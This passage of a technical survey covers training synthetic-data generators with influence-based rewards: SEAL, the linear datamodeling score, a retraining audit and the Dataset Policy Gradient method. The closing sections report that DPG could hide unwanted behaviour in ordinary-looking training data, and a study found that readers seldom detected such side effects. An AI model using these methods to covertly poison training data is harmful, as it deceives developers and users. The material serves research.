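The measured effect gave the best result in every column, although its advantage on the other benchmarks was small. A second round raised the win rate to 56.8% and the MT-Bench score to 7.09. The paper's headline gain of 46% on MT-Bench appears to compare improvements over the model before fine-tuning, since the score itself rose by only 6% in the first round. The experiment did not include a gradient-based influence score among the alternatives, so it does not show whether measuring the effect works better than estimating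 it.

Scoring took 13.4 seconds per example for the 8-billion-parameter model, so scoring 10,000 examples one after another would take about 37 hours. Li, Yu and Xiong ran the measurements in parallel on eight H100 graphics processors. A smaller target model also reduces the time: TinyLlama took 3.5 seconds per example. A generator trained on the effects measured in TinyLlama wrote data that improved four larger models from different families. Yu and Xiong's reversed estimate, described earlier, approximates the same effect with much less computation.

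### SEAL

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) measure the effect of a whole set of generated text over a short fine-tuning run. Their method, SEAL, uses one model as both generator and target. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of the passage's implications. The researchers then fine-tune a copy of the model on the passage and the list. The reward is the copy's accuracy on questions about the passage, which it answers without seeing the text.

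The reward is for the whole list, so repeating a useful implication doesn't increase it unless the repetition itself helps. Scores for single examples don't account for this effect of repetition, which is one source of non-additivity.

They tried GRPO, the algorithm used by OptimSyn and SynPro, but found training unstable. Instead, they sampled five self-edits for each of 50 passages, tested each in three fine-tuning runs, and trained the model to reproduce the best one per passage. One round took 750 fine-tuning runs and about six hours on two H100s.

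After two rounds, Qwen2.5-7B answered 47.0% of questions correctly on new passages, compared with 39.7% using its own self-edits before this training and 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone. With edits written by the much larger GPT-4.1, it scored 46.3%. In a second task, SEAL chose data augmentations and training settings for visual puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, but the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

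Length may explain part of the gain on passages. The trained model's self-edits seemed to be longer, so Zweiger and colleagues tried asking for longer ones directly. They also tried other kinds of text.

| Instruction to the model | Before training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7% | 47.0% |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0% | 52.1% |
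| Rewrite the passage in different ways | 49.4% | 55.6% |
| Turn the passage into questions and answers | 37.3% | 48.7% |

Adding the word "long" to the instruction improved the result more than two rounds of reinforcement learning did. Training still improved the result with every instruction, by 2.5 to 11.4 points, so length was not the only factor.

SEAL's lead over untrained self-edits also shrank, from 7.3 points to 2.8, when Zweiger and colleagues combined self-edits for 200 passages in one training run. The reward had measured only the effect of learning one passage. Jyo Pari, a co-author, told VentureBeat (2025) that larger models are better at adapting themselves in this way, but that the team had not tested transfer to entirely new domains.

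### Less expensive measurements of progress

The most direct reward would come from generating a full dataset, training the target model on it and measuring the result. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* points out that this gives one reward per training run instead of one per example and could take thousands of times as much computation as ordinary reinforcement learning for language models.

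Some researchers avoid training the target model and put the help in its prompt instead. In *WST* (2025), a teacher model writes instructions for a student model, and the teacher's reward is positive only if the student does better than its own average over ten unaided attempts. *Sherpa* (2026) rewards a teacher for a student's improvement after a tutoring dialogue, and penalises repetition and bad formatting. These rewards measure the student's actual improvement, but text that helps in a prompt may not be good training data.

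Others reward a property that should lead to progress. *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (2026) adjusts problems until they reach a target difficulty, for instance when the student's accuracy drops below a threshold. Failure takes little computation to measure, but a problem the student fails may be ambiguous or impossible rather than instructive, so the method filters problems before training on them.

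### Loss of variety under a measured reward

A generator can become narrow even when the reward is measured. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran a version of SEAL on Qwen3-8B for four rounds. They left the original passage out of the fine-tuning data, so accuracy depended on the generated text alone. In two of the four conditions, the model also wrote its own instructions for making a self-edit, and in one of these it could consult an archive of the best and worst earlier instructions. The table shows accuracy on questions about 200 passages kept out of training.

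| Rounds of training | List implications | Rewrite the passage | Own instructions | Own instructions, with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 50.3% | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 46.9% | 27.9% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 43.6% | 28.1% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 36.5% |

The best instruction, which was to rewrite the passage, gave steadily worse results with training. Accuracy fell even on the training passages, from 49.6% to 43.3%, so overfitting alone doesn't explain the decline. With the archive, accuracy started very low because the model had set the learning rate too high. It rose for two rounds and then fell.

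The model's own instructions also became nearly identical. On a scale where 1 means the same text, the average similarity between the five instructions proposed in each round rose from 0.79 to about 0.92 without the archive and from 0.81 to 0.98 with it. Cheong and colleagues suggest that slightly better instructions won on many passages and so dominated the data for the next round. Each reward compared one self-edit with others for the same passage and did not favour variety across passages.

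The decline may have other causes. Qwen3-8B had already been through reinforcement learning, unlike the model in the original experiment, and Cheong and colleagues reused settings tuned for the older model. They did not train a generator on influence estimates, so the experiment cannot show whether estimated rewards would have been any more or any less stable.

### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers often check influence scores with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which compares predicted and actual effects of training on random subsets. *Daunce* (2025), a paper on data attribution, describes the procedure:

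1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, such as half of the data.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on a test example.
3. Predict each subset's effect by adding up the influence scores of its examples.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the measured outputs.

A value of 1 means the scores put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means they do no better than chance. Suppose five subsets rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by score and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by the results of training. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8.

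The highest scores can be inaccurate even when the LDS is good, because random subsets all contain a similar share of any unusual group. In the invented pool described earlier, a random half contains about 50 of the 100 artefacts, give or take 5, so the artefacts raise the prediction for every subset by nearly the same amount.

If effects add up and training is free of noise, the LDS, a correlation across random subsets, equals the correlation between score and usefulness in the pool. The artefacts would therefore lower the LDS only from about 0.43 to 0.38. With 100 subsets, the LDS varies by about 0.09 by chance, so nobody would notice the drop, even though the artefacts made the top-scoring 1% slightly worse than a random draw.

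Redundancy is also harder to see in random subsets. A random half contains both copies of a duplicated example only a quarter of the time, whereas top-k selection takes both whenever they score highly. In Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, even additive scores fitted directly to retraining results explained only 58% of the variation between new subsets on one fine-tuning task, while a model that included interactions explained 67%.

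In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), the LDS and a more targeted test ranked the methods differently on one task. The paper's method, Source, had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10 image classification, but on that task it beat the other methods in a test that removed chosen subsets of the data and retrained the model. The LDS also dropped sharply for every method when each subset left out only one example. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) therefore reports separate tests of data selection and wrong-label detection alongside the LDS.

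### A retraining audit

A developer who plans to train on the highest-scoring examples can test the scores by retraining at several selection strengths. With a pool of 100,000 examples, the developer could train once on the top 1,000, then on 1,000 drawn at random from the top half, fifth or twentieth of the ranking. Keeping the number of examples fixed separates the effect of stricter selection from the effect of dataset size.

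The developer compares each selection with a length-matched baseline of 1,000 random examples with the same distribution of lengths, and with one ordinary random baseline shared by all the selections. Training with five seeds for each of these nine conditions takes 45 runs. The developer measures the loss on the reference set and on a second reference set from the same task that is not used for scoring, selection or tuning.

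The results might look like this, using invented numbers. Scores are in standard deviations above the pool's average, and the other columns show how much further the loss fell than with ordinary random selection.

| Drawn from | Average score | Selected data, reference set | Length-matched data, reference set | Selected data, second reference set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.014 |
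| Top fifth | 1.40 | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| Top twentieth | 2.06 | 0.034 | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.006 |

If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.005, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.003. The improvement from the top half to the top fifth is therefore clear, but a gap of 0.003 could easily be due to chance.

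The developer then plots measured gain against average score. If scores were usefulness plus independent normal error and effects were additive, the points would lie on a straight line through zero. Given a gain of 0.015 for the top half, that line predicts gains of 0.026, 0.039 and 0.050 for the stricter selections. The measured gain stays close to the line at first but is only 0.021 for the top hundredth.

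Such a bend means either that the highest scores are wrong or that the examples' gains do not add up when the examples are used together. To find out which, the developer can mix 200 examples from the top 1% with 800 random ones, for which the line predicts a gain of 0.010. A gain near that would mean that the examples are useful in small numbers but redundant together. A gain near 0.004, a fifth of the full selection's gain, would suggest that the individual scores are too high. Telling these results apart takes about ten seeds for both the mixture and the random baseline, which brings the total to 60 runs.

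The length-matched baseline shows how much of the gain the developer could get without influence scores. In the top 1%, length accounts for 0.018 of the 0.021 gain. Other surface features, such as answer format, need their own baselines.

The second reference set detects data that suit only the examples in the first. Here, the top 5% is no better than the top 20% on the second set, and the top 1% loses most of its gain. The second set must stay out of the generator's prompts as well as its reward. When Li, Yu and Xiong used AlpacaEval's test questions as seed prompts, the win rate on that test rose from 54.9% to 57.6%. A developer who uses the second set to choose the selection strength needs a third set to measure the final result.

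For a generator, the number of training updates takes the place of selection strength. The developer saves the generator at several points, has each version write the same amount of data, and trains the target model on each version's data. The baselines should include the untrained generator, instructed to write equally long text. For SEAL, that baseline would have shown that a one-word change to the instruction gave a larger gain than training the generator.

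The audit takes less computation than the scoring if each run passes over its data once. Sixty runs process 60,000 examples, whereas computing gradients for the whole pool at four checkpoints takes about as much computation as training on 400,000 examples. But a result for 1,000 examples may not hold for a much larger dataset, since redundancy can grow with size.

A badly chosen target can pass every comparison of reference-set losses, because both reference sets come from the same task. Detecting the problem requires the test on fresh questions described in the first section. Harm to other abilities can be found only by testing those abilities. When Zweiger and colleagues had SEAL learn a series of passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. The reward did not penalise this, because it covered only questions about the current passage.

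## What a generator learns when influence is computed through training

The rewards measured by training in the previous section trade off covering a whole dataset against scoring each example separately. *Learning To Simulate* (2018) scored whole datasets. A learned policy chose a simulator's settings, and its reward was the accuracy a new model reached after training on the simulator's data.

In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) avoid the trade-off. Their method, the Dataset Policy Gradient (DPG), trains the target model on a large batch of generated texts, then uses metagradients (derivatives taken through the training run) to give each text its own reward. OptimSyn and SynPro (Yu and Xiong) combine influence with other checks, but DPG rewards only the effect on a chosen target. Its experiments therefore show what a generator writes when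 influence is the only reward.

### A reward for every text

Each update of the generator has four steps:

1. The generator writes four paraphrases of each Wikipedia article in a batch.
2. A fresh copy of the target model trains on all the paraphrases, each with a weight of 1.
3. A program measures the target, Φ, on the trained copy. It then works backwards through the training run to find how Φ would change if each paraphrase had slightly more weight.
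4. GRPO compares the four rewards for each article and updates the generator.

If a higher Φ is better, the reward for text i is

reward = ∂Φ / ∂wᵢ, with all weights equal to 1

In the earlier example with duplicates, the loss was (x − 1)² + (y − 1)², A and its copy A′ each raised x by 0.6, and C raised y by 0.5. If the generator writes all three, training moves the parameters to x = 1.2 and y = 0.5, which gives these rewards:

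- A and A′: −2 × (1.2 − 1) × 0.6 = −0.24 each
- C: −2 × (0.5 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5

Gradient similarity at the starting point ranks A above C, so using it would train the generator to write more of A. Using the metagradient instead trains the generator to write less of A and more of C.

However, a metagradient describes only the effect of a small change in an example's weight. Both copies of A have a negative reward, yet deleting one of them would raise the loss by 0.12. The two measures conflict because each copy moves x so far that two copies overshoot the best value and one falls well short of it. Smaller training steps make such conflicts rarer.

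*MAGIC*'s near-exact metagradient predictions were also for small changes. When training left out a random 1% of the data, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with a Gemma-2B model's real losses, but they were less accurate when more data was left out. DPG can tolerate this limitation because it recomputes the metagradient after every generator update. Each metagradient takes about three to five times as much computation as the training run itself, but one covers every text in the batch.

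### The theorem and its assumptions

Thrush and colleagues prove that these rewards push the generator in nearly the right direction. Let F be the average value of Φ for target models that train on the generator's texts. The developer wants to follow the gradient of F, but computing it directly would require many training runs. DPG follows the gradient of a substitute, F′. In F′, the texts come from the current generator, and a change in the generator changes only their weights:

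wᵢ = probability of text i under the changed generator / probability under the current one

If the changed generator would write a text 1.2 times as often, it gets a weight wᵢ of 1.2. At the current generator, the derivative of wᵢ is the gradient of the text's log-probability, which ordinary policy-gradient methods multiply by the reward. By the chain rule, the metagradient is therefore the correct reward for each text under F′.

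F and F′ differ because writing a text more often produces a different amount of noise than giving it more weight. Suppose half of the texts have a gradient of 1 and half have a gradient of 0. Under F, the changed generator writes the first kind 60% of the time, so the average gradient is 0.6. Under F′, half of the texts are still of the first kind, but each has a weight of 1.2, so the average is also 0.6. The variance of a single text's gradient is 0.24 under F and 0.36 under F′.

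This difference matters less when the target model trains with large batches and small steps. The theorem states that

size of (∇F − ∇F′) = O(η^¼ B^−½ + √(ηT))

where η is the learning rate, B is the batch size and T is the length of training. The theorem's statement defines T as the number of steps, while the proof uses it for total training time, which is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The O(·) hides unknown constants, so the formula describes how the error shrinks but not how large it is in any particular run.

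The proof also assumes that the target model trains with plain SGD, that the generator uses a simple policy gradient instead of GRPO, and that the functions involved are smooth. An additional assumption in the appendix is that the training loss is convex, which is not true of language models. The experiments used GRPO and worked best with the Adam optimiser. Thrush and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for Adam but do not prove it. The theorem therefore makes the reward plausible but does not guarantee that the method works in practice.

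### The experimental setup

The generator in every experiment was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The prompt, which did not mention the target, was to rephrase a Wikipedia article while keeping its meaning and all its content. Paraphrases could be up to 128 tokens. Thrush and colleagues switched off GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

| Target | Target model | Training steps per update | Texts per update | Generator updates |
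|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR code in the weights | GPT-2 | 96 | 98,304 | 200 |
| "67" in the weights | GPT-2 | 96 | 98,304 | 40 |
| Smaller weights | GPT-2 | 96 | 98,304 | 10 |
| Lower loss on text in another language | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1 | 1,024 | 120 |
| Lower loss on an identifier | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1 | 1,024 | 360 |

Each training step used 1,024 texts. For "67" and the smaller weights, Thrush and colleagues also tried computing the reward through 1 or 8 training steps. They made more generator updates to keep the total number of texts the same, and always tested the result with 96 training steps.

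### Patterns in a model's weights

The first target was a picture in the output layer of GPT-2, a matrix that turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. Thrush and colleagues picked a square of 21 × 21 weights and assigned each weight a pixel of a QR code. The loss they minimised was the average over these 441 weights of

ln(1 + e^(−20 × Y × change in the weight))

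where Y is 1 or −1 depending on the colour of the pixel. This is small when each weight moves in the direction its pixel requires. After training on the generator's paraphrases, the directions of the changes formed a QR code that a phone could scan. The researchers ran this experiment once and did not separately test the generator on unseen articles during its training.

They used a smaller picture, the number 67 in 6 × 7 pixels, to compare versions of the method on unseen articles. Only the version that used Adam and computed metagradients through 96 training steps got all 42 pixels right. Its first run came close, and a second run with a different sample of articles succeeded. Using more training steps in the reward generally made the results more stable, but the number of steps was only weakly related to performance.

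The paraphrases remained readable. In samples from the successful type of run, the generator was still describing a rally co-driver's career after the last update. The samples contain some oddities, such as a misplaced capital letter and a reply asking for an article that the prompt should have supplied, but nothing that hints at a picture. Thrush and colleagues did not test whether people or automatic filters could tell these texts from ordinary paraphrases.

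However, the text became unreadable when the target was to reduce the overall size (ℓ² norm) of the output layer's weights. Samples from the 8-step version were already confused after 8 updates, and by update 48 they were mostly unrelated words and fragments of code. Only the Adam versions of DPG made reasonable progress on this target, and their reductions were small.

The target did not require readable text, and nothing penalised the generator for moving away from its original behaviour, so the gibberish was not simply the result of a bad influence estimate. It may really have helped to shrink the weights, so it is not necessarily an artefact. A developer who also wants readable data has to include readability in the reward or reject unreadable texts.

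### Paraphrases that change language

In the next experiments, the target was a lower loss on German, Spanish, French or Italian translations of LAMBADA, whose passages come from stories. Thrush and colleagues used 2,320 passages in each language for the reward. The articles were in English and the prompt did not ask for a translation, but the Adam version of DPG learned to write in the correct language in all four cases. Its output also stayed varied, as measured by entropy.

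The printed samples from the Spanish run, which started from an article about an Armenian politician, show how this happened. After 59 updates, the text was an English dialogue between the politician and invented characters. After 89, it was mostly in Spanish, and after 119, it was a Spanish story that no longer mentioned the politician. In this sample, the generator had stopped paraphrasing the article and was imitating the target text.

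Thrush and colleagues compared the Adam version with five other rewards:

- SGD metagradient: the same method with SGD in place of Adam.
- Whole-dataset reward: the target model's result after training, shared by all the texts in its dataset.
- Embedding similarity: how close a text is in meaning to the LAMBADA passages.
- Levenshtein distance: how few changes of single characters would turn a text into the passages.
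- fastText: the probability that a language classifier gives to the target language.

None reliably taught the generator the correct language. The whole-dataset reward produced four different rewards per update, or 480 over the run, whereas DPG produced 1,024 per update, or 122,880 over the run.

In rare cases, a baseline found the right language but collapsed into repeating a few words. In the example printed in the paper, the fastText generator for Spanish was repeating short phrases about "el año" (the year) almost endlessly by update 59. The classifier needs only Spanish words, so repetition does not lower the reward. Repeated phrases would do little to help a model predict stories, which probably explains why the Adam version of DPG did not collapse in the same way.

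### An identifier copied through the reward

The last target was the loss on a UUID, a random-looking identifier of 32 characters. The identifier appeared in neither the prompt nor the generator's initial texts, yet the generator learned to write it. After 109 updates, a printed sample had the format of a UUID but contained only zeros. After 159, a sample contained several similar strings with some of the correct parts. By update 209, none of the article remained, and the output started with what appears to be the full identifier, followed by an unrelated mathematics problem.

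This works because partial matches also earn a reward. A text with the right format or a few correct characters slightly lowers the target model's loss on the identifier, so GRPO makes similar texts more likely. As this process repeats, the generator gradually learns the whole string. Neither the SGD version nor the whole-dataset reward taught the generator any part of it.

The reward alone can therefore transmit target text word for word. This is an extreme form of the leak possible with OptimSyn's MedQA questions, although a single short string is much easier to copy than hundreds of questions. Copying the identifier also correctly solved the stated problem, because few texts could lower the loss on a string as much as the string itself.

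### Gradient similarity and Adam

When the target model trains for one step with SGD, the metagradient is proportional to the dot-product form of gradient similarity. With Adam, the two differ even after one step.

On its first step, Adam moves a parameter by approximately

η × g / √(g² + c)

where g is the batch's gradient for that parameter and c is a small constant, 10⁻⁹ in these experiments. If g is 0.001, doubling it changes the step by less than 0.1%. If g is 0.00001, doubling it increases the step by 77%. An example that pushes in the same direction as the rest of the batch therefore adds almost nothing, while one that tips a nearly balanced parameter can have a large effect. SGD would double the step in both cases, so gradient similarity gives the first example too much credit.

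Deng and colleagues point out that Adam's running averages also carry a change in one step's gradient into later steps. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) reports that, in a run with Adam, estimates that accounted for the optimiser had a correlation of 0.999 with the examples' actual effects, compared with 0.843 for estimates based on SGD. When the researchers instead estimated the value of examples by retraining, the values under SGD and Adam had a correlation of only about 0.06.

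Inaccurate attribution does not fully explain why SGD failed in DPG. In the main experiments, the SGD versions used SGD both to compute the reward and to test the resulting data, so a metagradient through 96 steps of SGD was exact for that kind of training. Those versions failed too. SGD may have been a poor way to move the chosen weights within 96 steps, even though Thrush and colleagues tuned its learning rate.

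### Longer training and another model

In an appendix, Thrush and colleagues test whether the language results depended on the exact setting in which the generator learned. They took 10 million tokens from each trained generator and used them to train both the target model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and its base version, which had not been part of the generator's training. This took roughly 150 steps with Adam, instead of the single step used for the reward. They then tested both models on LAMBADA passages that had not contributed to the reward.

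The table gives perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. The first number in each cell is for the instruct model and the second is for the base model.

| Training data | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133.9 / 93.1 | 204.3 / 163.0 | 89.2 / 65.1 | 129.3 / 89.3 |
| Untrained generator | 141.0 / 89.5 | 218.4 / 144.8 | 97.3 / 59.5 | 145.0 / 82.8 |
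| fastText reward | 127.7 / 91.8 | 368.0 / 311.3 | 91.2 / 63.9 | 211.2 / 127.0 |
| SGD metagradient | 98.7 / 61.3 | 53.6 / 33.6 | 47.8 / 30.6 | 86.9 / 53.7 |
| Adam metagradient | 64.0 / 35.0 | 31.1 / 20.2 | 33.1 / 18.5 | 43.1 / 24.0 |
| LAMBADA passages themselves | 43.8 / 30.4 | 17.9 / 14.3 | 21.9 / 14.5 | 29.9 / 18.7 |

The Adam version was the best generator in every column, and its data helped the base model at least as much, in relative terms, as it helped the model used for the reward. The generator had learned to write text that helps models predict stories in the target language. These results are evidence that it had not just found a quirk of one model or one training step.

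The test is limited because the base and instruct models are closely related, and the test passages come from the same dataset as those in the reward. The results do not show that the models became better at Spanish in general. There was no comparable test for the patterns in GPT-2's weights. These patterns depend on the position of individual weights in one model, so there is little reason to expect the same data to produce them in another.

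More surprisingly, the SGD-trained generator did not write in the correct language, yet its data lowered the instruct model's perplexity by 26% to 74%, more than any other baseline. Thrush and colleagues claim in their main text that data from SGD-trained generators did not help even when the target model later trained with Adam, but these results contradict that for the language targets. The generator may have learned to write in the style of a story without switching language, though the paper includes no samples to confirm this. One-step SGD, and therefore gradient similarity, produced useful training data without teaching the generator the language.

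The fastText baseline seems to have collapsed in Spanish and Italian, where its data made perplexity much worse, but not in German and French, where perplexity barely changed. The repetition in the printed Spanish sample therefore probably occurred in Italian too. The embedding, Levenshtein and whole-dataset rewards left perplexity close to its starting value on the instruct model, so they show no sign of a similar collapse.

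Training directly on the LAMBADA passages gave the lowest perplexity. The comparison is inexact because Thrush and colleagues tuned that training separately and let it repeat the passages up to ten times. Still, a developer who already has suitable target text may not need a generator to imitate it. DPG is more useful when the target, such as a property of the weights, is not text a developer could train on.

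### Accurate influence on a stand-in target

More accurate attribution addresses only the first of the three failures, in which the estimate differs from the real effect. It cannot correct a badly chosen target and may make the consequences worse, because the generator optimises for that target more effectively. The picture in GPT-2's weights was harmless, but Thrush and colleagues warn that attackers could use the same technique to hide unwanted behaviour in ordinary-looking training data.

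*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used DPG to study how training data can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. The researchers measured the behaviour with a judge model, but DPG needs a differentiable target, so they used a proxy: how much more likely the model was to give answers that showed the behaviour than neutral ones.

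The stand-in rose throughout training for all eight behaviours that Ye and colleagues studied, but the behaviour itself usually peaked between updates 20 and 50 and then declined. The preference for academic careers, for example, peaked at 0.163 and had fallen to 0.077 by update 100. They therefore chose the version of the generator whose data produced the highest measured level of the behaviour.

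This looks like a Goodhart failure of the target, but the experiment does not fully separate that from estimation error. The reward came from a single training step, while the tests fine-tuned a model for about 75 steps. A generator could get better at influencing the first step without producing data that work well over the full run. The highest score is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best measurement and each measurement averaged only three datasets.

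Ye and colleagues also tested whether human readers could identify a dataset's effect, a test missing from the experiments on GPT-2's weights. They built datasets with DPG and three other methods, and asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read samples and choose each dataset's effect from eight options. The researchers identified the intended effect in 21% of trials and a frontier language model in 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many datasets had several effects, and counting any of them as correct raised the scores to 63% for the researchers, 86% for the model and 50% for guessing. Reading the data was therefore a weak check for people, but the texts contained clues that a language model could use.
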